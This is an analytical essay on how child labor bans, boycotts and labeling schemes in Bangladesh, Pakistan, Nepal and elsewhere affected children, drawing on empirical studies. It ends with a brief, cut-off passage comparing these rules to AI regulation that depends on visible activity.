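Unlike the other countries, Bolivia loosened its restrictions on child labor in 2014. It allowed 12- and 13-year-olds to work for others with permission, let 10- and 11-year-olds work for themselves, and gave all of them the same minimum wage and benefits as adults. The economists Lakdawala, Martínez and Vera-Cossio found that children under 14 became almost 4 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of about 22 percent (*Reducing child labour*, VoxDev, 2025).

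Child labor inspections more than doubled between 2013 and 2017. Child labor fell most near the labor ministry's offices and in visible jobs, such as work in shops and workshops. Street vending and work at home changed much less. The effect faded after Bolivia reversed the main parts of the law in 2018. The researchers concluded that informal employers had stopped hiring young children to avoid attracting inspectors, even though hiring them had become legal.

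This is probably the closest parallel to Bangladesh's garment factories, where owners reacted to scrutiny before any rule required them to. But two other things could explain some of the effect. A child entitled to the minimum wage costs more to employ, and Basu's model predicts that a large enough cost will end the job. The study also compared 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, so if employers replaced the younger children with slightly older ones from other families, the difference between the groups would overstate the total reduction.

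The researchers found no evidence that the law made work safer for the children who still had jobs. More than 65 percent of child workers had been in hazardous occupations before the law, and over a third had been injured in the previous year.

### Whether export income reduces child labor

A boycott also reduces what a country earns from exports. If export income helps families keep children out of work, a boycott could do harm even if it doesn't target child workers.

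Edmonds and Pavcnik (2005) studied what happened when Vietnam lifted its restrictions on rice exports. According to *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023), they found that child labor fell fastest in the rural areas where the price of rice rose most. Higher prices could have increased child labor by making children's work in the fields more valuable, but they also raised the incomes of families that sold rice, and the gain in income seems to have mattered more.

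India's tariff cuts let in cheaper imports, which threatened jobs in previously protected industries. Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova (2010) found lower school enrollment in places where these industries employed a larger share of workers. This fits the idea that families cut back on schooling when they lose income. Because the study compares places with one another, it can't show whether the tariff cuts reduced schooling in India as a whole.

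Exports can also draw young people out of school, as Brazil's coffee boom did. Abman and colleagues cite research in Mexico that linked new export factory jobs to lower high-school attainment, and a study of many countries that found lower high-school enrollment where exports relied more on low-skilled labor.

These results differ partly because the income went to different people. A higher rice price paid the whole family for its crop, but factory jobs open to teenagers gave them a reason to leave school. Bangladesh's garment industry had both effects, because it employed mostly women but also hired girls. A boycott that shut the factories would have cost many mothers their wages, while one that led owners to replace children with adults might have raised the income of some other families. The Vietnamese result is therefore a strong argument against shutting the factories but a weak one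 against removing children from them.

### Trade agreements with child labor clauses

Abman and colleagues came closer to testing foreign pressure itself. They combined household surveys from 101 developing countries with records of regional trade agreements, some of which require members to abolish child labor. They compared each country in the three years before and after an agreement took effect, then compared agreements with and without a child labor clause. They describe their study as the first systematic evidence on such clauses.

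After trade agreements without a child labor clause, child employment fell and school enrollment rose, especially among those aged 14 to 17. This supports the view that trade can reduce child labor by raising incomes. The clauses increased employment among 14- to 17-year-olds and, to a lesser extent, among younger children, and reduced school enrollment in both groups. Abman and colleagues suggest that when a family loses the income of a child under 14 because of a ban, an older sibling has to work more.

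This result matters for the debate over trade sanctions, but it measures the effect of a clause against agreements without one. If an ordinary agreement reduces child employment and one with a clause reduces it by less, the clause is estimated to increase child employment, even though fewer children are working than before. Many 14- to 17-year-olds can also work legally, so not all of their jobs count as child labor. The drop in enrollment is more worrying than the increase in employment.

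Abman and colleagues argue that the timing of an agreement is close to random for any one country because several governments have to ratify it. This makes the estimates for trade agreements as a whole easier to trust, but it helps less with the estimates for child labor clauses, because governments choose whether to include them. If agreements with clauses tend to open different industries to trade, or to come with other labor and environmental rules, those factors may account for some of the difference attributed to child labor bans. The study also doesn't record how each country carried out its promise, so it treats fining employers, forbidding parents to send children to work, and doing nothing as the same policy.

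### What these designs can show about a foreign boycott

The sibling comparison in India is the most useful guide to what happens inside a family when a child's pay falls. A similar study in Dhaka could have compared the siblings of dismissed garment workers with those of similar children who kept their jobs. Without such a study, the Indian result makes it plausible that some siblings of dismissed workers went to work, but we can't use it to estimate how many, because dismissal takes away the whole wage rather than just lowering it.

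Comparisons of children born a few months apart, as in Brazil and Mexico, give the most reliable estimates of what an age limit does to the children it covers. But they can't detect effects that are the same for both groups. If a boycott closed a factory, a girl of 13 and a girl of 15 would both lose their jobs, and the comparison would show no effect. It would also miss any change in adult wages, and Basu and Van thought a ban might help by raising those wages.

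The Brazilian and Mexican results weaken the claim that removing children from work always backfires. But both are middle-income countries, where more families could probably manage without a child's wage than in Bangladesh in 1993. Mexico also had public money for schooling and workplace inspectors. A foreign boycott provides neither, so it may not work as well.

Studies of export prices and tariffs show what happens when a whole district gets richer or poorer. They are the best evidence on the effects of a general boycott of a country's goods, like the one the Child Labor Coalition called for. They are less relevant to the Harkin Bill, because the bill exempted certified goods.

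Of these studies, only the trade-agreement study examined pressure from abroad, but a government that signs such an agreement gets better access to foreign markets in return. The 1993 bill offered Bangladesh nothing and threatened its access to a market it already had. Harm to a group as small as the children in Bangladesh's garment factories would also be unlikely to show up in national averages, and a survey that records only whether a child works would miss a move to a much worse job. Detecting such a move requires following children from one job to the next, which none of these studies did.

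## How child labor moved or was hidden in other export industries

Campaigners also pressured the makers of soccer balls in Pakistan and of hand-knotted carpets in India and Nepal. Researchers who visited villages and workshops there sometimes saw changes that a national survey would miss. They found fairly good evidence that some children kept stitching balls at home or hid when inspectors came. There is much weaker evidence that the pressure drove children into more dangerous trades.

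### Four possible outcomes for a child

When buyers threaten an export industry over child labor, a child who works in it may stop working, take a job in an industry the buyers don't watch, make the same product at home or for a subcontractor, or stay in the factory and hide from visitors. A buyer who tours the factory sees no children in any of these cases and needs other evidence to tell the cases apart.

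| What happens to the child | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Leaves work | Repeated interviews with the same child that also ask about unpaid work |
| Moves to an industry the rule doesn't cover | A dated work history, and a comparison with similar children whom the rule did not affect |
| Makes the same product for a subcontractor or at home | Tracing goods back from the exporter, and checking output against the number of registered workers |
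| Stays in the factory and hides | Visits without warning, and interviews with workers away from the factory |

A simple check for soccer balls is to compare a center's output with the number its registered stitchers can make. An average worker stitches two or three balls a day, so a center with 20 registered stitchers can make 40 to 60. If it delivers 90 a day, unregistered people are stitching too.

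It is hard to show that a child has stopped working altogether. Edmonds (2003), in *Should we boycott child labour*, assumed that a child who loses one job can nearly always find other work, because there is so much to do in her own household. Being on a school register isn't proof either, since many children both study and work.

Some trades that a boycott doesn't cover were dangerous all along, and people also mistake this for displacement. Suppose researchers count 500 children in brick kilns a year after a boycott of carpets. If 500 children worked there before the boycott, it probably moved nobody into the kilns. The boycott may still have been badly aimed, because it did nothing for the children at greatest risk. In a 1999 survey of research on child labor, Basu recommended that any ban on a single sector should depend on the sector's working conditions rather than on where its goods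 are sold. That advice makes sense whether or not boycotts move children into other trades.

### Soccer balls in Sialkot

In the 1990s about three quarters of the world's soccer balls came from Pakistan, mostly from villages around Sialkot. Subcontractors paid people by the ball to stitch the panels together at home or in small workshops. The International Labor Rights Fund's *Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry* (1999) cites a 1996 ILO study's estimate that more than 7,000 children aged 5 to 14 stitched full time. They earned 20 to 22 rupees a ball, or about 50 to 55 US cents.

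The manufacturers first denied using children, according to CorpWatch's *PAKISTAN*. In February 1997 the Sialkot Chamber of Commerce and Industry signed an agreement in Atlanta with the ILO and UNICEF. It gave the industry 18 months to stop using children under 14 in work that harmed them or interfered with school. Joining was voluntary, but manufacturers that joined were to move stitching from private homes, which monitors could not enter, to centers open to inspection. The partners also promised schooling and help for families that lost income.

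In September 1996, FIFA, world soccer's governing body, adopted a code that covered child labor, safe working conditions and the right to form unions. According to the International Labor Rights Fund, the narrower Atlanta agreement kept this code from ever coming into use.

Save the Children, which joined the program, studied the families before the changes took effect. It surveyed 428 households and held 46 group discussions, according to a summary by the International Labor Rights Forum (formerly the International Labor Rights Fund). Its report, *Stitching Footballs*, found that 81 percent of the child stitchers worked to help their families meet basic needs. Their earnings made up 23 percent of household income on average. Only 20 percent of the children were in school, though 58 percent had some education.

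Long hours of stitching could damage children's finger joints and strain their eyes. But Save the Children considered stitching safer than making surgical instruments or bricks, the other important local industries, which exposed workers to heat, sharp tools, toxic substances and dust. It warned that if the industry removed children hastily, some might start making surgical instruments instead. The comparison supported the gradual removal that Save the Children already favored, but it is hard to dispute that sewing is safer than grinding metal.

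The International Labor Rights Fund, a campaign group, reported that local activists had found many children working to pay off their parents' debts. Save the Children, however, found that contractors made small advances to families but that the advances did not tie the families to a manufacturer. Save the Children's sample was meant to represent villages throughout the district, so its findings are probably the better guide to how common debt bondage was.

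### What happened to the children who stitched balls

The ILO reviewed the program in November 1998, a year after it began, and the International Labor Rights Fund summarized the results. Thirty-six manufacturers had joined, about half of those in the district, and they produced 65 to 70 percent of the district's exports. Only 18 of them had moved production to monitored centers, which would account for about a third of exports if those 18 were of average size. The other 18 still sent some work to children at home. About 5,400 children attended the program's education centers, and many of them also stitched part time at home.

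The ILO's monitors found 163 children in the 379 centers they visited. The 15 monitors worked in pairs, so each pair had more than 50 centers to cover.

Between August and October 1998, a Pakistani organization, the Association of Network for Community Empowerment, made its own check of 23 randomly chosen village stitching centers and found children in eight, or 35 percent. With so small a sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 16 to 57 percent. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the ILO's. If a third of 379 centers had one child each, there would be about 130 children, fewer than the monitors found in a year. But if those centers typically had several children each, the monitors were missing most of them.

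Adult workers explained to the researchers that the monitors were well-known locals, so employers often heard that one was coming and hid the children. Contractors had also moved some stitching from the centers into homes. The researchers had a history of activism on child welfare, and the International Labor Rights Fund was campaigning against the industry. But the ILO's review confirmed the most important point, that children were still stitching at home.

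Some manufacturers had also moved production to neighboring districts, outside the monitors' area. Children there may have started stitching balls that children in Sialkot used to make, which would count as displacement even if no child moved.

The researchers heard reports that a number of children had switched to making surgical instruments, as Save the Children had feared, but the agreement may not have been the cause. Adults also said that families often sent children to the instrument workshops in the slow season for soccer balls, which was when the researchers visited. Families may well have done this for years before the agreement. To tell whether the switch was new, the researchers would have needed interviews with the same children in the busy season, or records from before 1997.

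According to an unsourced account on the blog Football Dynamics Asia (2006), the monitors found no children at the stitching centers after March 1999, and most production had moved from homes to centers. In the first year, they had found 163 children. The drop could also mean that employers had learned to expect the monitors and hid the children, but with most stitching done in the centers, there was less left for children to do at home. The program therefore probably ended most full-time stitching by children. It is less clear whether those children stopped working, because the monitors watched the centers and did not follow the children.

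### The women who stitched at home

When the work moved into centers, many women could not leave home to work there. Women made up 58 percent of the adult stitchers in the communities that Save the Children surveyed, and they stitched between cooking, childcare and feeding animals. Stitching was one of the few paid jobs open to them.

Save the Children predicted that family incomes would fall further as a result, but it could not put a value on the women's earnings. A rough estimate is possible because contractors paid women and children the same rate for work of the same quality. If a mother stitched as many balls as her child, she also earned about 23 percent of the household's income. If both had to stop, the family would have lost nearly half its income.

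The program responded by opening women-only centers. Football Dynamics Asia states that these secured women's jobs, but there may have been too few of them. In late 1998 the ILO was about to add 80 women-only centers to the 379 centers it already monitored. They would have made up 17 percent of the total, far below women's share of the adult stitchers. Unless the women's centers were much bigger than the others, or many women used the mixed ones, many women had no center to work in. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Elimination of Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry in Sialkot, Pakistan* also lists income-generation opportunities among the project's aims, but only for "selected families".

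Some women were still stitching at home in 2010. In a report on the industry worldwide, the International Labor Rights Forum found that female home-based workers earned the least and could lose their jobs permanently if they became pregnant. The Child Labor Coalition's *World Cup Profits Bypass Asian Soccer-Ball Stitchers* reported that 70 percent of Pakistan's ball stitchers were casual workers, often in breach of a law requiring contracts. Many women probably lost income, but neither source compares women's pay before and after the agreement, so they can't show how many women did or how much they lost.

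### Carpets and the RugMark label

Unlike the Sialkot program, RugMark put a label on each approved carpet. Importers paid a fee to use the label, and the fee funded schools. According to Foreign Policy in Focus, these schools also took in street children and children from industries that did not export.

Tes' *Battle looms* reports that Western customers shunned Nepali carpets in the mid-1990s, after the international media exposed the use of child labor. The RugMark labeling program later licensed 94 producers with 343 factories. Before the licensing, some officials and carpet magnates had argued that child labor could not exist because the law prohibited it, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

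Chakrabarty, Grote and Lüchters surveyed 410 households in the Kathmandu Valley and found that children were less likely to work where the carpet industry had a labeling program. Children were also less likely to work if the adults in the household earned more or the head of the household was educated. The organizations behind the labels made former child workers more likely to go to school.

The label seemed to work less well for poorer households. Using surveys from India and Nepal, Chakrabarty and Grote (2009), in *Child Labor in Carpet Weaving*, found a link between labeling and the removal of children from work in households above the subsistence level, but no significant effect in those below it. For their Indian survey of 417 households, described in *Impact of social labeling on child labor in the Indian carpet industry*, they defined that level by how many calories a family consumed.

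This is roughly what Basu and Van's model predicts, since a family that can't feed itself has to find work for its children somewhere. The result is also awkward for the label's supporters, because the poorest children were the most important to help. But the surveys may have included too few very poor families to detect an effect.

Comparisons like these can also make a label look more effective than it is. Parents who need their children to weave have a reason to choose an unlabeled factory. Suppose labeled and unlabeled factories each start with 20 child workers, and ten move from the labeled factories to the unlabeled ones. A survey would then find 10 children in the labeled factories and 30 in the unlabeled ones. The label would appear to have cut child labor by two thirds, although 40 children were still working. To rule this out, researchers would need to know where each family worked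 before labeling began.

A label also depends on inspectors finding the children. Social Science Space (2011) summarizes a conceptual article on the Indian carpet industry, which argues that labels may lack credibility because some of the people involved know much more than others. The article did not test this. The Globalist describes one visit in Nepal, when a loom master who expected a surprise inspection had told the children to run and hide. A boy named Jhalak stayed, and the inspector offered him a place at a RugMark rehabilitation center. If he had obeyed, the inspector might have seen no children.

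### The claim about prostitution in Nepal

The most alarming claim about the carpet trade comes from Kaushik Basu, who said that a boycott had sent Nepali children into prostitution. The study behind this claim is hard to locate. Basu's 1999 survey mentions prostitution in a footnote, but that footnote is about Bangladesh and cites a 1995 newspaper commentary by Sarah Bachman. Mother Jones (1999) made a similar claim about Bangladesh and attributed it to UNICEF researchers. These claims probably come from the follow-up visits in Dhaka, which provide no evidence about Nepal.

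Finding former carpet weavers in brothels would not be enough to show that a boycott sent them there, because traffickers were already taking girls from the carpet factories. Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness* (2000) described the factories as recruiting grounds for brothels in India and the Middle East. *Rape for Profit*, a Human Rights Watch report, cites estimates that Bombay had 100,000 brothel workers, that up to half came from Nepal, and that a fifth of the total were under 18. If the same share of the Nepalis were under 18, they included up to 10,000 girls. With trafficking on that scale, some carpet weavers would have ended up in brothels without any boycott. Keeping girls out of the factories might have protected a few of them from traffickers.

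To support Basu's claim, researchers would have to show that girls who lost carpet jobs because of the boycott entered prostitution more often than similar girls who kept theirs. Until such a study exists, the claim deserves little weight. It could be true, since losing a wage can make a girl easier to recruit. CNN's *Nepal carpet crisis pushing children into slavery* (2011) reported a surge in indentured child labor as demand for Nepali carpets fell, which suggests that lost export income can hurt children. But that report concerned a general fall in demand, and indentured labor is a different abuse from prostitution.

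### Children hidden from buyers and auditors

Concealment is easier to document, because the children can describe it themselves. Saleha, the girl who hid from foreign buyers in her garment factory in Bangladesh, told Alam that she had also spent two or three hours at a time on the roof in the scorching sun. Her account shows that buyers could visit a factory without seeing a child who worked there every day, but it doesn't show how many factories hid children.

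The dispute over the Harvest Rich factory, south of Dhaka, shows how hard it is to establish the facts afterwards. In October 2006 the National Labor Committee, an American campaign group, reported that 200 to 300 of the factory's 2,500 workers were children, which Harvest Rich denied. Representatives of Tesco, Hanes and Marks & Spencer came to inspect, and U.S. Embassy Dhaka's *Search for Alleged Child Workers at Harvest Rich* (2006) recorded what they and others said.

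The visitors found no child workers. They met several of the young people named in the report, who said they were 18 or older and had medical certificates to prove it. Stephen Jesseph, the head of WRAP, which had certified the factory, told the embassy that no bathroom or rooftop there could have hidden 200 children. Kalpona Akter, a labor organizer who had worked on the report, replied that the factory had fired the children in October and that it was keeping the others in its dormitories so they would not change their stories. A field representative of an American labor organization called the question of whether the factory had employed children "somewhat murky".

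The case came up in February 2007 at a US Senate hearing on another proposed import ban, this one on sweatshop goods. Sk Nazma, the founder of a Bangladeshi workers' organization, testified that Harvest Rich kept two sets of books and hid underage workers when auditors came (McGowan, 2007, *Senate Subcommittee Hears Mix of Views On Bill to Ban Import*). She said that children as young as 11 worked 11 to 14 hours a day.

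The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's summary of the hearing gives her numbers as "scores" of children aged 11 to 13 and 300 to 400 adolescents. Most of the alleged violations therefore involved teenagers who might have been able to work there legally for shorter hours. A few dozen younger children would also have been much easier to hide than the 200 Jesseph had in mind.

Everyone who gave evidence had something at stake. WRAP depended on fees from factories and had approved this one, while Nazma was describing her own organization's findings. The buyers' visit in November can't show whether the factory had ever employed children, because it would have looked the same if it had dismissed them in October. Records of who left and who replaced them might have helped, unless the factory falsified them. Jesseph himself told the senators that some companies "deceive and lie to auditors".

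According to the National Labor Committee, Harvest Rich fired more than 100 child workers, then seemed to reconsider after the committee wrote to it (*Write a Letter to Hanes, Wal-Mart, Puma and J.C. Penney*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). If the factory did dismiss the children, the exposure repeated what had happened in the 1990s. But the committee avoided one mistake of the earlier campaign by opposing the dismissals as well as the child labor.

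### Child workers in Dhaka's leather trade

In a later example, children have done hazardous work at tanneries that supply leather to the shoe and bag factories foreign brands deal with. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, told the brands about the problem.

According to Transparentem's *Report examines grim Bangladesh leather trade, links to West*, some companies responded that they got no leather from the tanneries but could influence related factories, and they offered support or made threats. Apex Footwear signed an agreement with several American companies to verify that all tannery workers were adults with protective gear. White Industry, a South Korean supplier, stopped buying materials from Bangladesh after American clients told it about child labor and pollution.

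White Industry's withdrawal had the same effect on the tanneries as a boycott. The Apex agreement kept the trade going, but unless someone also provides for the children, a tannery that promises to employ only adults has the same reason to dismiss or hide them as the garment factories had in 1993.

None of this shows that children moved to the tanneries from export garment factories. Even before the dismissals, most of Bangladesh's working children were in uncovered work, some of it dangerous. The children dismissed in the 1990s are now adults, so displacement today would mean that garment factories refuse to hire children, who then go to work in workshops instead. A survey of Dhaka's workshops could test this by asking each child whether a garment factory had refused to hire them because of their age, and what they did next.

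## Whether schools and stipends made removal safer

The 1995 memorandum offered child garment workers a school place and a monthly stipend, neither of which anyone had provided in 1993. It probably made leaving the factories safer for the eight or nine thousand children who enrolled. But inspectors found about 28,000 child workers over the next six years, and most of them never attended one of the schools. The stipend was also lower than a typical helper's wage.

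### What the memorandum required

The BGMEA, UNICEF and the ILO signed the memorandum on 4 July 1995, and the government of Bangladesh endorsed it. Survey teams would visit the factories and register every worker under 14. Owners would keep these children until school places were ready, but hire no more. The children would then move to the schools and receive the stipend of 300 taka ($7) a month. Owners would offer the vacant jobs to qualified adults in the children's families. Inspectors led by the ILO would check the factories for children and confirm that those who left had arrived at school.

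Owners could not meet the deadline without breaking the rule against early dismissal. They were to remove all child workers by 31 October 1995, but the survey ran until November and the first school opened in January 1996.

The deadline slipped by a year. In October 1996 the US embassy set a new one, and inspectors searching the factories for the remaining children found 5,674. Bellamy reported that more than 4,000 children were in 135 schoolrooms by then. Together these make nearly 10,000, close to the 10,500 children in the 1995 survey. Many owners may therefore have kept their registered children on for the extra year, as the memorandum required, although some of the 5,674 could have been new recruits.

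Two Bangladeshi organizations, Gonoshahajjo Sangstha and the much larger Bangladesh Rural Advancement Committee (BRAC), ran the schools. BRAC already taught close to a million poor children in neighborhood schools with about 30 pupils each. Lessons were free and took two and a half hours a day, and over 95 percent of pupils completed the three-year course. The garment workers' schools also offered three years of teaching, with basic health care. The partners planned to provide food as well, but no donor would pay for it.

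### Who paid and who inspected

UNICEF and the BGMEA agreed to fund the schools, and the ILO and the BGMEA agreed to fund the stipends. The BGMEA's share was about $1 million. The U.S. Department of Labor gave the ILO's project $867,273 in fiscal year 1995, $840,779 in 1996 and $375,572 in 2001. Italian and Norwegian donors later paid for job training and small loans to families.

The Department had announced that "teams of independent inspectors" would monitor the factories. In practice, each of the 12 regular teams had two ILO monitors, a government official and a representative of the BGMEA, whose members' factories they were inspecting. The BGMEA kept trade unions and non-governmental organizations off the teams, arguing that these groups lacked objectivity.

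The teams graded each factory. They visited A factories, which had a clean record, every four months, B factories every two months, and C factories, where inspectors had found children, every month. In 1997 only 42 percent had an A. If about 2,100 factories were operating, each team would have had to visit at least three every working day to keep to this schedule.

According to New Tactics, the ILO trained the inspectors to advise owners rather than police them, and the inspectors looked only at child labor, not wages or working conditions. This made owners more willing to let them in. But the partners never agreed on a transparent system of penalties, so an owner who broke the rules mainly risked more frequent visits and the loss of American customers.

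### The option of working and studying

The memorandum did not allow older children to work part of the day in a factory and study for the rest, although some of them wanted to. BRAC's short school day would have made this practical. A 13-year-old could have attended lessons and still worked five hours, the legal daily limit for 14-year-olds.

A few companies had found their own compromises. Two garment manufacturers, Oppex and Intersport, opened schools on factory grounds for their under-age workers and offered stipends. Levi Strauss found child workers at two of its Bangladeshi suppliers and agreed that the children would go to school on full wages and benefits until they turned 14, when they would get their jobs back.

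There were good reasons to reject part-time work. The Factories Act barred children under 14 from factories altogether, and owners had ignored the limit on hours for older children. An inspector can see whether a 12-year-old is in the building, but can't easily tell whether she will leave after five hours. American buyers also wanted factories without children, and the 1993 Harkin Bill made no exception for part-time work.

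The rule did not stop children from combining school with work elsewhere. Shahjahan, the pupil with a job in a tailoring shop, worked a longer day than a part-time factory job would have allowed. Alam noted that the program did not encourage this, but the inspectors had no power over tailoring shops.

The Levi Strauss arrangement avoided both problems, because the children stopped working and their families lost no income. Extending it to all 10,500 children in the survey, at a typical wage of $12 a month, would have cost about $1.5 million a year, compared with about $900,000 for the stipends. The industry could have afforded to replace the children's wages in full, since the difference was about 0.04 percent of its annual exports.

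### How many children reached a school

When Alam wrote, 8,067 (76 percent) of the 10,547 registered children had enrolled. New Tactics puts the total before May 1998 at over 9,740, in 353 schools. With 30 pupils each, those schools would have had room for about 10,600 children, nearly the same number as in the survey.

That number was much too low. In a 2004 joint summary of their evaluations of the years 1995 to 2001, UNICEF and the ILO reported that inspectors had identified 27,951 child workers by the end of 2001, of whom 8,517, or 30 percent, had enrolled in the schools. This enrollment figure is lower than the one from New Tactics, and the reason is unclear. On either figure, few of the roughly 17,400 children found after the first survey went to the special schools, since enrollment rose by no more than 1,700 after Alam's count.

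Some of these children didn't qualify because they were over 13 or had already been to primary school. The joint summary also cited poverty, too few schools, and families who didn't know about the program and its stipend. Some owners probably hid children from the first survey, and others must have kept hiring them, since children who were under 14 in 2001 had been under 8 in 1995.

The U.S. Department of Labor lists almost the same number of children, 27,923, as "withdrawn" from hazardous work, which means only that they left the inspected factories. Most did not move to the program's schools, and the Department's summary does not record where they went.

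The share of factories using child labor fell from 42.5 percent in 1995 to 4.5 percent in 2000, according to New Tactics. The joint summary gives about 7 percent for 2001 and 1 percent for 2003, so either the 2000 figure was a little low or the share rose briefly. If the factories using child labor still employed about a dozen children each in 2000, some 1,300 children remained in the BGMEA's 2,500 factories, down from more than 10,000.

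Concealment probably doesn't explain much of this fall, since inspectors later found another 17,400 children and returned to the worst factories every month. But they visited only the association's members. Bangladesh also had thousands of unregistered garment workshops, by one estimate around 20,000, and some of these worked for the registered exporters. *New Report Reveals Worker Exploitation Rife in Hidden, Subcontracted Tiers*, an article in the trade publication texfash, notes that exploitation in this part of the industry is still poorly understood.

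The schools were also only one cause of the fall. Inspections and the fear of losing American orders would have pushed children out anyway, as the 1993 dismissals show. Kolben (2003), in *International Standards and Voluntary Monitoring*, gave the program much of the credit for the Harkin Bill never becoming law. That is doubtful, because the bill had failed to pass before the program existed and Harkin kept reintroducing it afterwards.

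### What families gained and lost

The stipend replaced 60 to 75 percent of a typical helper's wage. For better-paid children, such as Sabeena, it replaced only a small fraction. The table compares some possible cases, assuming the stipend arrived in full.

| Monthly wage before | Monthly income afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Child helper on 400 taka | 300 taka stipend | −100 taka |
| Child helper on 500 taka | 300 taka stipend | −200 taka |
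| Sabeena on 2,200 taka, with overtime | 300 taka stipend | −1,900 taka |
| Child helper on 500 taka | 300 taka stipend, and 930 taka earned by a relative who takes the job | +730 taka |

The offer of a job for an adult relative could be worth far more than the stipend. If an unemployed aunt took over a child's job at the legal minimum wage for a helper, her wage and the stipend together would be more than double what the child had earned. But a family with no adult free to work gained nothing from the offer, and factories often paid less than the minimum. New Tactics reports that the BGMEA agreed to offer these jobs, but not how many relatives got them.

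Pupils often didn't receive the full stipend, and every pupil Alam interviewed was still owed money. Some field workers, eager to fill their schools, had promised more than 300 taka. Children who had already finished fifth grade got no help from the program if their factory dismissed them, because the special schools taught nothing more advanced.

The program took only registered children, so it excluded nearly all the children dismissed in 1993. This rule also gave owners a reason to dismiss more children before the survey teams arrived, and Bhattacharya accused them of doing so.

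The program's defenders can reply that no agreement in 1995 could have undone the dismissals of 1993, and that the dismissed children would have been hard to trace. They can also argue that the stipend was not meant to match a wage, since the children also received free schooling and health care. The BGMEA and the ILO both stressed that the program needed the employers' cooperation. Harsher terms might have led the owners to refuse to sign, as they had in May.

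These replies are reasonable, but the first also supports the gradualists' argument that schools should be ready before anyone threatens an industry. The first school opened more than three years after Harkin introduced the bill.

Another objection is that the money could have done more good. "We have spent millions of dollars on 8,000 children," a senior ILO worker told Alam, adding that the money itself could have transformed their lives. The American grants and the BGMEA's pledge total about $3.1 million, or about $360 for each of the 8,517 enrolled children. That is two and a half years' wages for a helper. UNICEF, Italy and Norway contributed more. But much of the money paid for inspections, which affected the whole industry, so the schools cost less than the per-child figure suggests.

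### What became of the pupils

Very little is known about the pupils' later lives. The evaluations of the garment program had no reliable count of how many pupils finished. Irregular and missing stipends were a major reason for dropping out. BRAC's ordinary schools had excellent completion rates, but they mostly taught children who had no factory wage to give up.

The job training came too late for many of the children it was meant for. The ILO and UNICEF applied for Italian money in June 1997, and the project began in late 1999. By then, a child who was 12 in the 1995 survey was 16. According to an ILO evaluation, many of the children had left school at 14 and were working or impossible to trace.

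In all, 2,692 children (1,345 girls and 1,347 boys) received vocational training, equal to about a third of the number who enrolled in the schools. Most of the child garment workers were girls, so girls were probably less likely than boys to be trained.

The partners signed a second memorandum in 2000 and stopped the stipends. UNICEF and BRAC later left the education program because so few pupils remained. The committee that ran the program had met 26 times by October 1996, but it met only three or four times a year from 1997 to 1999 and not at all after April 2000.

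UNICEF and the ILO concluded in a joint summary that most families whose children lost factory jobs and went to the schools suffered a significant loss of income. About 80 percent of the children questioned later said that they ate less after losing their jobs. In 1997, UNICEF had stated as a finding that children had turned to sex work, but the two agencies more cautiously described this claim in their summary as the subject of "considerable speculation and reporting".

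None of this shows how the pupils would have fared without the program. The children who just missed registration would have made a useful comparison group, but the evaluations did not use them.

In *Education as a Preventive Strategy against Child Labour*, Hickson (2003) evaluated a UNICEF program that used schooling to prevent child labor in 30 countries. The countries had not collected data systematically enough to show how effective the program was overall. Hickson also warned that schools could contribute to child labor themselves, because beatings and discrimination gave children reasons to leave.

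### Whether cash payments can do better

Economists have since tested payments to poor families much more carefully, often with randomized trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the money. Jacobus de Hoop and Furio Rosati reviewed this research in *Cash Transfers and Child Labor* (2014) and found broad evidence that payments conditional on schooling or similar requirements reduce the number of children who work and the hours they work. They found no evidence at the time that cash payments increased child labor.

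Even small payments to poor families can greatly reduce child labor. In *Poverty Alleviation and Child Labor* (2012), Eric Edmonds and Norbert Schady studied a lottery in Ecuador that awarded poor mothers a payment worth less than 20 percent of what a working child typically earned. Among children who were in school when the payments were awarded, the money reduced paid work by 78 percent and unpaid work in the family's business or farm by 32 percent. It had little effect on children who had already left school.

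The garment stipend replaced a much larger share of a child's wage, but it went to children who were already working. A family that has managed without a child's wage may need only a little help to keep her in school another year, while one that already depends on the wage has to replace most of it. Paying the garment workers' younger siblings to stay in school might therefore have prevented more child labor for the same money, although it would have done less for the children who were losing their jobs.

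The benefits may also end when the payments do. In *You Get What You Pay For* (2014), Edmonds and Maheshwor Shrestha reported on a trial among children connected with carpet factories in Kathmandu. When families received money for school attendance, the children went to school more and wove carpets less. After the payments stopped, attendance and weaving returned to the levels of children whose families had received nothing.

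This counts against the decision to end the garment stipends in 2000. New Tactics reports that the ILO's later projects in other countries dropped the stipend because of its cost and offered job training and small loans instead. Those may be cheaper, but a loan replaces a child's wage only if the family can earn more with it than they have to repay.

A payment can even increase child work if it is too small to cover the full cost of going to school. De Hoop, Rosati and two colleagues studied a randomized trial of such payments in the Philippines in *Child Schooling and Child Work in the Presence of a Partial Education Subsidy* (2019). Some children who had neither studied nor worked began to do both, and their earnings helped to pay for their schooling. They may well have been better off, but anyone judging the program only by the number of working children would have counted them as a failure.

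In Bangladesh, the harder problem is extending stipends to all working children. The garment stipend cost about $84 per child a year. Paying it to all 5.7 million working children aged 10 to 14 in the mid-1990s would have cost nearly $480 million a year, or about 30 percent of the garment industry's export earnings. A program that large would have needed government money or foreign aid. In UNICEF's *Bangladesh Faces Mixed Progress as Child Labor Persists for 138 Million Children*, Rana Flowers, the agency's representative in the country, said that hazardous child labor had fallen but the overall child labor rate had stagnated. She called for a stronger social protection system to support families.

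## Whether AI standards could push risky work out of view

Like rules against child labor, rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on what outsiders can see. A customs officer can see a shipment of shirts, and the public can see a company launch an AI model, but it is much harder to see what happens in a backstreet workshop or on a company's own computers.

When a rule applies to an activity only if it comes with some visible sign, a company can comply by ending the activity or by continuing it without the sign. If continuing is cheaper and nobody checks where the sign is absent, the rule may reduce what outsiders see much more than it reduces the activity. In Bangladesh, garment exporters reassured American buyers by dismissing child workers, some of whom then did worse work in places the buyers never visited.

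An AI law displaces risky work only if companies change what they do because of the law. If the law never covered some kind of work, as the carpet boycott never covered brick kilns, that is a gap in coverage, and the analogy doesn't apply.

### Release rules and unreleased models

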